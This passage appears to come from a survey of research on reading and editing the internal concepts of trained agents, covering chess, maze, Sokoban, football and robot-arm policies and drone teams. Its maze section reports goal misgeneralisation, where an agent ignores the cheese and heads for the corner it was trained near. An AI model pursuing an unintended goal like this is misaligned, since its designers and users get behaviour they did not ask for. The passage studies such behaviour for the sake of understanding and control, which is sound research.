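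A better test is to use the name to predict what an edit will do. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program similar to AlphaZero, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding that input, and a related method for the layers that move information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the features responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

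In the main example, White can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature appeared to mark squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was not active on h7. If that description is right, activating the feature there should lower the probability of the capture. Lin and colleagues copied the feature's value from a defended square to h7, and the probability fell to 9.3%.

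They also took a feature that marks the player's own pawns and turned it off at square g2. The probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% they got by removing the pawn from the board. Comparing an edit with the real change it is supposed to represent is a strong test of whether the feature is labelled correctly. This was a fairly easy case, though, because the feature comes from the first layer, where switching off a pawn feature is close to deleting the pawn from the input.

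A weak effect can also be misleading. The checkmate depends on a bishop that protects the queen on h7, and three features in different layers carry this information. Blocking the bishop's contribution to all three lowered the probability of the move only to 23.4%. When the researchers subtracted twice each feature's normal contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. They conclude that the network stores similar information in several layers, so removing one copy may have little effect even if the concept is important. But subtracting twice the normal contribution reverses a feature rather than removing it, so the larger drop may overstate how much the network relies on the bishop.

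These edits are better evidence that the features are named accurately than the win rates in Go and StarCraft. However, they all come from one chess position, and Lin and colleagues measured only next-move probabilities. They didn't test whether the same edits would work in other positions, or whether they would let someone choose how the network plays the rest of a game.

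## Editing goals and plans inside trained agents

The edits to the chess network changed the probability of one move. In mazes and puzzles, researchers have also checked where an edited agent ends up and which route it takes.

### A maze agent with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes ignores it and goes to the top-right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent still navigates well but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

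The two goals conflict at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances were enough to predict its choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. A good route depends on the walking distance alone, so the agent seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

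About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, the researchers found eleven channels with high values near the cheese.

To test what these channels do, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the eleven channels' values from that run into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also something else. Cheese in a new place may still call for the same action at that square, so the 40% is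 not a success rate.

The difference was smaller when the researchers averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swaps changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the second maze was random and 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. At most squares in a maze only one direction makes sense, so the average can hide a large effect at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

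### Moving the goal with one activation

The researchers then edited the channels by hand. In channel 55, they held one of the layer's 32,768 activations at 5.5 while the agent walked. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. In other mazes it didn't go to the matching part, much as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese.

To measure this, they calculated how strongly the edited agent favours the direct path to a target. If the path takes $n$ steps, the measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions:

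$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the path has three steps and the agent takes the correct action with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The product is 0.216, and its cube root is 0.6. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable.

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the researchers targeted each open square in turn. The average per-move probability of following the path to the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are not the rates at which the agent reached the target. On a ten-step path with a per-move probability of 0.695, the agent has a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly at the first attempt, though it may still arrive after a detour.

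Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find, which real cheese affects but editing the eleven known channels does not. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. They made the agent more likely to reach these squares, but it still tended to follow its old habit instead.

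The researchers also built a "cheese vector" by taking a whole layer's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector from the agent's activations as it moved through the maze, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In most of the mazes shown, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the agent could already see the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when added, so an operator can't assume that reversing an edit will reverse its effect.

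The cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector seems to represent the cheese's location more than its value to the agent. An operator who wanted the agent to stop seeking cheese anywhere in the maze would therefore need a different vector for each location.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The maze edits specify only a destination. Bush and colleagues looked for a route inside their Sokoban agent. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game's rules to plan with. Its network has three layers with memory, each holding 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

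The researchers guessed that the agent plans with two concepts for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either concept takes the value NEVER if the agent will not make that move.

Each linear probe had only 160 weights and was trained to read one concept from the 32 activations at a single square. Including the eight neighbouring squares in the input barely improved these probes, although it greatly improved comparison probes that read the raw board. The network must therefore keep most of the information about a square's future at that square's position.

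The researchers also used probes to look for the plan as a list of moves, such as the action the agent will take in five steps. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares of the board rather than as a list of moves. This makes the plan easier to edit, because someone who wants the agent to avoid a square knows which activations to change.

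If the arrows are a plan, they should improve when the network has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became steadily more accurate.

Another test used levels in which an obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor had length 2 and three extra steps when it had length 14. In several of the levels, the probes show the planned path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the agent drops the bad push.

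### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues rewrote parts of it. A probe has one vector, $w$, for each option, such as LEFT or NEVER. Adding this vector to the activations $g$ at a square makes the network represent that option more strongly there:

$$g' = g + w$$

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. Without edits, the agent took the short route.

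The researchers added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route at every step of the episode. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

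| Layer edited | Agent's route, concept vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, concept vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route, their results had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have redirected the agent in many levels and others in very few. Merely disturbing the squares of the short route may sometimes make the agent choose the other one. The best evidence that the content of the edit matters is therefore the gap between the two kinds of vector. For a box's route, this gap is 76 points in the third layer but only 25 in the first.

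An edit that is too weak doesn't change the plan, while one that is too strong probably pushes the activations outside their range in training, so the later layers no longer process them properly. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong.

Leaving out the NEVER vectors reduced the success rate, especially for the agent's own route. The network keeps revising its plan as the agent moves, so without these vectors it could presumably find the short route again.

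Bush and colleagues also tried edits that they withdrew partway through an episode. They made 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked if it had no extra time to think. They added a vector for stepping into the corridor, a vector for pushing the nearby box out of the way, or both, and stopped as soon as that box moved, leaving the agent to play the rest of the level on its own. With these edits, the agent could solve levels it had always failed. A brief edit can therefore change the outcome of an episode if it covers the decisive moment. The choice of layer mattered here too. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step was highly successful, while the vector for the box did no better than random vectors.

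The long-route result is stronger evidence of control than the rescued levels. The agent could also solve most of the rescued levels with extra thinking time and no edit, so an edit that merely made it play better would look like a success in them.

In the long-route test, by contrast, a better player would still take the short route. Training also gave the agent a reason to prefer it, since the discount factor of 0.97 made the final reward worth about a quarter less after a ten-step delay. An edit that only damaged the agent would often leave the level unsolved. To succeed reliably, an edit has to change what the agent is trying to do without harming its ability to do it.

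### How the network extends and prunes its plans

These edits apply to only a few squares, yet the agent changes its whole route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) helps explain why. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of another Sokoban agent with the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. In many of the network's 96 channels, a high value at a square means the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there.

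They counted 59 of these "path channels". Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, to match the number of other channels, still reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan in stages:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
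2. Each update extends these marks by a square or more, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, the network writes a negative value. The same weights that extend a path carry this value back along it and erase the dead end.
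4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To check the third stage, the researchers found moments when a planned step had faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This kept the step from fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away. In the channels for nearer moves, it worked 48.9% of the time, probably because negative values have other uses there.

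This mechanism may explain how the long-route edits work. A NEVER vector on the short route could act like a wall, causing the network to prune the path leading to it. A direction vector at the start of the long route would give the network a piece of path to extend. Taufeeque and colleagues did not repeat those edits, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

They did make their own agent choose a longer path in one level. Before the first move, they wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The network seems to have no explicit measure of a path's length. It prefers short paths because they usually connect first. They made the edit only once, and the network's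 memory carried it forward. However, one level is too little evidence to judge how reliable the method is.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared ways of changing the agent's next action, using 10,000 moments from ordinary play. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, and adding probe vectors for the same concept did so 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes do worse because the probes also weight channels that merely correlate with the plan.

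The 20.7% is far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved with probe vectors for the agent's route, but the networks, probes and tests were all different. The 20.7% came from trying to change the agent's very next action, often while it was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movement have little influence. Bush and colleagues set up a fork, repeated the edit and judged the whole route. A concept vector can evidently work well for choosing a route even if it works poorly for choosing the next move.

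Knowing the mechanism also allowed a lasting repair. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards, its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 increased the size of the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. With larger factors, the plan could get stuck in a loop.

### A fork where contrasting activations fails

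The cheese vector and the Sokoban probes both depend on differences between activations in contrasting situations. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes a simple task in which this approach fails. An agent walks from a start square to a goal by an upper or a lower route. It was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and it takes the upper route 43% of the time. The aim is to make it prefer one route.

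The usual method is to collect activations from trips along each route, average each set and add the difference to the network. But this network has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the fork, every trip begins with the same observation and therefore the same activations, $h$. The contrast is

$$h^{+} - h^{-} = h - h = 0$$

The activations do differ later, once the agent is on one route or the other. The average difference therefore reflects where the agent goes after the choice and gives no information about how to change the choice.

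Poupart and colleagues' alternative uses the actions as well as the activations. It asks how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of the action the agent took, and weights the answer by how good the result was:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation and $G_t$ is the total score from step $t$ onwards, under a temporary reward for the desired behaviour. The baseline $b$ is a typical score, so only results better or worse than usual count. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use this calculation to update a network's weights, but here it produces a vector to add to the activations and the weights don't change.

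For example, suppose one activation $h$ decides the choice, and the agent goes up with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$. At the fork $h = 0$, so the probability is 0.5, and the gradients of the log-probabilities of going up and down are 0.5 and −0.5. If the upper route scores 1, the lower route scores −1 and the baseline is 0, each trip contributes 0.5, so the average is $v = 0.5$. Adding twice this vector sets $h$ to 1 and raises the probability of going up to 0.73. The contrast between the activations would have been zero, because $h = 0$ at the fork on both trips.

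The table shows how often the agent took the requested route in the experiment.

| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Two other contrast-based methods | 0.45–0.49 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Retraining the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Policy gradient steering performed almost as well as retraining, and worked about as well with only one example trip per route. An operator can also restore the original agent by removing the vector.

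Contrasts work in Sokoban because the agent commits to a route in advance. It always takes the action it ranks highest, and its activations contain its plan before it reaches a fork. In the two-route task, the agent in effect makes a weighted random choice at the fork, so there is no plan to read or edit beforehand. A person can edit a concept about the future only if the network already represents that future.

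The gradient method avoids this requirement, but the vector it produces doesn't correspond to a named concept. The operator has to score the desired behaviour to get a vector that makes it more common. As Poupart and colleagues point out, the vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means. The vector may also change other things, and nobody can check it against the state of the world as they could a named concept such as "the door is open".

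### Beyond small grids

The maze and Sokoban networks process images with convolutions, which keep neighbouring squares next to each other in the activations, so the researchers could find a square's activations at the matching position. Bush and colleagues expect this to fail for many other agents, such as networks without convolutions that control the joints of a simulated robot. For those agents, an analyst would have to search all the activations in a layer and would need a different idea of what the parts of a plan might be.

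Within Sokoban, the findings hold up fairly well. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more training runs. Bush and colleagues successfully edited two agents with different numbers of layers and updates, as well as a network without memory. In that last network, which has 24 blocks of layers, the edits had to be four times as strong. They worked very well in the first block even though the probes were more accurate in later ones, so the block where a plan is easiest to read may not be the best one to edit. Some of the agents' behaviour remains unexplained, such as how Taufeeque and colleagues' agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

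Bush and colleagues also trained the same type of agent on a small version of Pac-Man, another grid-based game, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the concept for the agent's route that had worked in Sokoban. They could read a version limited to the next 16 steps, perhaps because moving ghosts make longer plans less useful. They did not test edits in this game.

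Policy gradient steering doesn't need a grid, and Poupart and colleagues also tried it on teams in a football simulator. Steering raised one team that rarely passed from 6 completed passes per match to about 30, although results varied widely between matches. But when they steered a team that already passed often, using the same goal and that team's own matches, its completed passes fell from 70 to 28. The method depends on the example matches containing useful information about which player's action led to a success.

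*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a readout of the model's activations predicted fairly well how committed the model was to an action, but adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random vector of the same size. In robotics, *ManipScope* (2026) recommends checking whether an internal edit moves a robot arm towards the intended target, because a change in the arm's motion doesn't show that it is pursuing a new goal.

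## Steering robot policies during a task

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output movements for a robot. According to *STAR* (2026), RT-2 established the approach. Its designers took a model that already handled images and text and trained it further on recordings of robots. OpenVLA, a later model, outputs one small movement at a time. Another, π0.5, has a separate network, the *action expert*, which produces a sequence of movements at once.

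Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as an increasingly common extra stage, since good demonstrations are expensive. Most of the steering experiments used models without this stage, so they are evidence about sequential control more than about reinforcement learning. The central difficulty is the same with or without reinforcement learning, because changing a robot's movement changes what it sees next.

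### Neurons linked to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found concepts without any labels by using the model's own vocabulary. In part of each layer, every neuron $i$ has an activation $m_i$, which depends on the input $x$, and a fixed vector $v_i$, which does not. The output of that part is the sum

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

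Each $v_i$ lies in the same space as the network's final output, so the researchers could calculate which words it makes more likely. For one neuron, the top words included "fast" and "quickly". To steer the robot, they chose a group of neurons with similar words and set only those neurons' activations to a fixed number.

The researchers tested OpenVLA in simulation on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a collection of tasks for a robot arm. With the "fast" neurons switched on, the gripper moved 27.73% further on average than with the "slow" neurons switched on. This figure compares the two edits with each other, not with the unedited robot, and the researchers don't report how often the edited robot completed its task.

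The researchers also steered a physical arm that moved soft toys. They had trained the arm's model on demonstrations at three heights and three speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. Over ten runs per setting, the "low" edit produced the lowest paths, but the "high" edit gave results similar to no edit. The same pattern appeared with "slow" and "fast". Editing random neurons had little effect, so the choice of neurons mattered.

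The speed test on the arm gave weaker evidence than the height test. The arm carried out only the unedited movements, while the program recorded what each edited model would have done at the same moments. The test therefore shows that the edit changed the next action, but not what would happen if the arm slowed down and the model received different images as a result.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another physical arm. They switched on neurons for "red" or "yellow" to make the arm approach poker-style chips of that colour. The results overlapped with those for random neurons, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

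### Adjusting the strength at every step

A fixed edit can help in one part of a task and do harm in the next. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting a mug in a microwave. Without an edit, the arm stays too low to place the mug properly. A strong fixed edit raises the arm but keeps it raised at the opening, so the mug hits the top of the microwave.

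A neuron whose top word is "fast" may not give direct control over speed, because the model computes each movement from the current observation alone, while speed depends on how the arm's position changes over several steps.

Their solution is a feedback loop:

1. Measure the concept's current value, $c_t$, such as the height of the gripper.
2. Subtract it from the target, $c^*$, to get the error, $e_t = c^* - c_t$.
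3. Use the error to set the strength of the edit, $\alpha_t$.
4. Set ten motion-related neurons to that strength, let the robot move, and measure again.

The simpler version sets the strength with a standard formula from control engineering:

$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I\, S_t + K_D\, \Delta_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of the errors so far, and $\Delta_t$ is the change in the error since the previous step. The first term responds to the current error, the second grows if the error persists, and the third weakens the edit when the error is shrinking. Babu and colleagues set the three constants to 4, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the gripper is 0.3 metres below its target, after being 0.4 metres below it one step earlier, and the errors so far sum to 2. The strength is then 1.2 + 1 − 0.1 = 2.1.

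This formula does not account for whether the robot is completing its task. The second version replaces it with a small policy, trained with PPO, that chooses a separate strength for each neuron. Its reward combines the height or speed with task success. The researchers trained a new controller for each task, starting from the formula's behaviour.

The table shows the speed results, all from simulation. The LIBERO figures are averages over four groups of tasks, and BridgeData V2 is a second set of tasks.

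| Method | LIBERO, speed (cm/s) | LIBERO, success | BridgeData, speed (cm/s) | BridgeData, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.2 | 71.4% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| Feedback formula | 14.3 | 72.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback steers effectively while preserving success. The BridgeData results support this, since the learned controller made the arm 26% faster and more successful. On LIBERO, however, neither controller changed the average speed. The researchers argue that pauses for grasping distort the average, but their alternative measure, which counts only fast movement, barely changed either.

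Height on LIBERO followed the same pattern. The average was about 0.79 metres with no edit and with either controller, and success stayed between 71% and 74%. A fixed strength of 10 gave similar height and success. The controllers avoided the damage caused by a strong edit but showed little sign of controlling the concept. One possible reason is that the ten neurons came from a search for all six directions of movement, including "up" and "down", and the formula gives every neuron the same strength.

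### Making the smallest edit that works

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used labelled examples to train a linear probe for each concept. At every forward pass, the probe reads the concept from the average activations, $x$, as $\hat\xi = W \cdot x + b$. If the reading is already within the desired range, the activations stay as they are. If it is below the minimum, $\xi_{\min}$, the method adds the smallest vector that brings it up to that value:

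$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

For example, if the reading is 0.2, the minimum is 0.7 and $W$ is (0.6, 0.8), the method adds (0.3, 0.4), which raises the reading to 0.7.

The researchers tested this on π0.5, in 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 runs on a physical arm for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | No edit | Reworded instruction | Word-linked neurons | Smallest edit |
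|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold the coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick the banana for the blender, not the fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick the glass bowl for the oven, not the plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

This is good evidence of control over a whole movement, because the researchers named the desired outcome beforehand and edited the robot while it acted. The physical robot arm also picked up an object with every method, but the researchers did not test whether it could then finish using the blender or the oven. They trained the probes on runs of the unedited robot in the same tasks, so the results don't show how well the probes work in new tasks.

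Controlling a concept's value does not always control behaviour. In the mug example, the formula guarantees that the probe's reading is in range, but the robot still held the mug by the rim in 26% of runs.

Directly restricting the robot's commanded movements also worked well for limiting how high it lifts an object. Internal edits therefore seem most useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as which object to pick up.

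Steering can also start only after something goes wrong. In 40 real-world trials, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) first let a navigation model run unedited. If the model got stuck in a loop or committed to a wrong choice, an operator switched on a vector associated with reasoning before acting. This improved the success rate, but a person had to spot each failure, and triggering the edits automatically remains an open problem.

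### A second policy that edits the first

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) steered a team of small flying robots by freezing their original policy and training a second one to edit its activations. The original policy flies each robot to a goal while avoiding obstacles and other robots. Unlike most VLAs, it had learned by reinforcement learning.

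At each step, the frozen policy combines information about the robot, its neighbours and nearby obstacles into 30 activations. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features, turns these into feature values. The researchers had already selected the features that correlated best with the behaviour they wanted. For each selected feature $j$, the second policy chooses a multiplier $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$:

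$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the feature's original value and $\ell'_j$ is its edited value. The autoencoder converts the edited features back into activations, and the rest of the frozen policy uses these activations to set the thrust of the four rotors.

The second policy learns with PPO from a reward for the new behaviour and a penalty for crashes. It also receives information about the new task, such as the desired velocity or the location of nearby cameras. Das and colleagues trained one such policy for each of three behaviours and tested each in 1,000 simulated environments with eight robots.

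| Behaviour and measure of error | Error, no edit → edited | Episodes without a collision | Robots reaching the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set velocity (m/s off target) | 0.322 → 0.085 | 99.0% → 98.7% | 88.8% → 89.9% |
| Fly in a square (average relative error in distances) | 28.0% → 8.6% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 99.7% → 99.4% |
| Avoid cameras (sightings per episode) | 3,597 → 1,151 | 99.1% → 96.5% | 92.4% → 91.2% |

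The edits changed the behaviour a great deal while only slightly reducing performance on the original task. By contrast, a fixed edit to a single feature made the squares worse, with an error of 46.6%, and no robot reached its goal safely. An edit that suits a robot on the left of the square may be wrong for one on the right, so the edit has to depend on where the teammates are.

Both the multiplier and the offset mattered. With offsets alone, the robots avoided cameras almost as well as with both, but only 45.8% of episodes were free of collisions. With multipliers alone, they barely changed their behaviour. Limiting the edit to selected features also helped. When the second policy could change all 30 activations directly, the robots made worse squares than the unedited team.

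The researchers also flew four physical robots in formation, with all the computation on board. They show example flights in which the edited team stayed closer together, but they give no success rates and no guarantee that an edited team is safe.

This is strong evidence that editing activations can control the course of an episode, but it is weaker evidence about named concepts. The researchers choose a behaviour by writing a reward, and the second policy learns how to use the features. An operator could not tell from the edits what the robots will do. The frozen policy had never encountered cameras, so for the behaviour involving them the researchers selected features related to sideways movement, speed and distance from obstacles.

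### Features that break the whole task

Jin and colleagues tried to find sparse autoencoder features for particular events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They located key moments in the arm's path, grouped similar ones, and ranked the features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. They then silenced the top-ranked features one at a time.

Silencing selected features in OpenVLA reduced average success on LIBERO from 68.0% to 48.8%, while silencing random features made almost no difference. In π0.5, silencing a single feature in the part of the network that processes images and text had little effect. Silencing a top-ranked feature in the action expert reduced success from about 96% to between 0% and 15%, depending on the layer and the ranking method.

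If a feature represented a specific event in one task, suppressing it should reduce success most in that task. Jin and colleagues tested this by selecting features for events in one task and suppressing them both there and in another task. For OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, a milder edit reduced success by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. The features seem to contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping, so a large drop in success is weak evidence that a feature's event label is right.

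The robot's success also depended on how long an edit lasted. In 12 tasks, the researchers silenced a feature in π0.5's action expert, starting only from situations in which the unedited robot succeeded. The robot still succeeded in 83.9% of runs when the edit covered about the last 10 steps, 71.1% when it covered about the last 30, and 16.7% when it covered the whole run.

Replacing a robot policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction can disrupt the robot, even when the reconstruction is very accurate. In the last layer the researchers tested in OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but using its reconstruction without editing any feature reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%. Small errors can change the model's choice of movement and then build up over the episode. For their feature edits, the researchers therefore kept the original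 activations and added only the change caused by the edit.

Some milder edits changed a movement without making the robot fail the task. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it succeeded in all 30 trials. In another task, a different feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The researchers had picked the first feature at random, for comparison, so their ranking was not a reliable way to find features that control height.

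In a follow-up test with another feature, the same multiplier raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm. When the instruction had nothing to do with moving the bowl, amplifying that feature did not increase the lift. Amplification could adjust a movement the robot was already making, but the researchers found no evidence that it could start one.

### Adding back what reinforcement learning changed

Oh and colleagues studied what reinforcement learning had changed inside VLAs. In π0.5, the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements over a few rounds, often five. A small set of modules signals the current round to the rest of the action expert. These modules receive no images, instructions or information about the robot's progress on its task.

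Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from changes to these modules. On ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 42.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 89.1% after it. When the researchers kept only the changes to the modules and undid the rest, it still succeeded 87.5% of the time. One version of another model, GR00T N1.5, was an exception and lost most of its improvement.

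One output of the modules is a *shift*, a vector added to the action expert's activations. Oh and colleagues subtracted the shift before reinforcement learning, $b_{\text{base}}$, from the shift after it, $b_{\text{RL}}$. They then added the difference to the activations, $z$, of the original model, without changing its weights:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(b_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{base}})$$

The table shows π0.5's success rate at four values of the strength $\alpha$. The last column gives the share of the improvement from reinforcement learning that the best strength recovered.

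| Tasks | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 73.2% | 50.0% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 60.3% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 48.4% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 57.2% | 62.9% |

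The edit recovered between 46.1% and 89.5% of the improvement, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of four strengths, chosen after seeing the results. Doubling the shift worked best on LIBERO Object and ManiSkill, but on LIBERO Goal it made the robot perform worse than no edit did.

Oh and colleagues made a more selective edit to models already trained with reinforcement learning. They measured the activations along one shift direction and corrected them only when they differed from the average in successful runs. This raised success rates by 2 to 4 percentage points on all five sets of tasks, while random directions of the same size barely helped or did slight harm.

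These directions have no human-readable names such as "higher" or "slower". Even "more successful" would be misleading, because a larger value along the direction correlated with failure at roughly half the positions in the network. An operator can use these directions to make a robot better at the task it trained on, but not to tell it to do the task differently.

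## What people learn from an agent's concepts

The directions that Oh and colleagues used to improve robot policies had no names, so an operator had nothing to read. Named concepts should be more useful to people, but a person can benefit from them in three separate ways:

- The person can predict what the agent will do.
- The person can do the task better without the agent.
- The person can correct the agent when it is wrong.

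Learning to play better, predicting what an agent will do and knowing how to change its behaviour don't always go together. Someone who watches a Connect 4 program may learn to play in the centre without being able to say where the program will move next. Someone else may predict exactly when a program will make a mistake but not know which concept to change.

### Predicting what an agent will do

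Researchers test prediction in several ways. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people read explanations of how two agents behave in a simulated rescue, then predicted an agent's next move. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used driving agents built to switch to a second policy, such as trying to hit other cars, after a certain event. Participants had to identify the event. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people looked for the features of a scene that had made an agent act unexpectedly.

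All three tasks have a right answer, so they test understanding better than asking people whether an explanation helped. None of them requires anyone to change the agent's behaviour. Agreeing with a program is weaker evidence of understanding, because a person who copies its every suggestion will agree with it perfectly.

### Learning a game from explanations

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether concept-based explanations make people better players. They used Connect 4, in which players drop tokens into columns to get four in a row, and Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently.

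Their concepts describe what a move does for the player's goal. In chess, "king safety" would count as a concept, but "knight on A4" would not. The Connect 4 concepts include blocking an opponent's win, making three in a row and controlling the centre. A template turns each combination of concepts into a sentence, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

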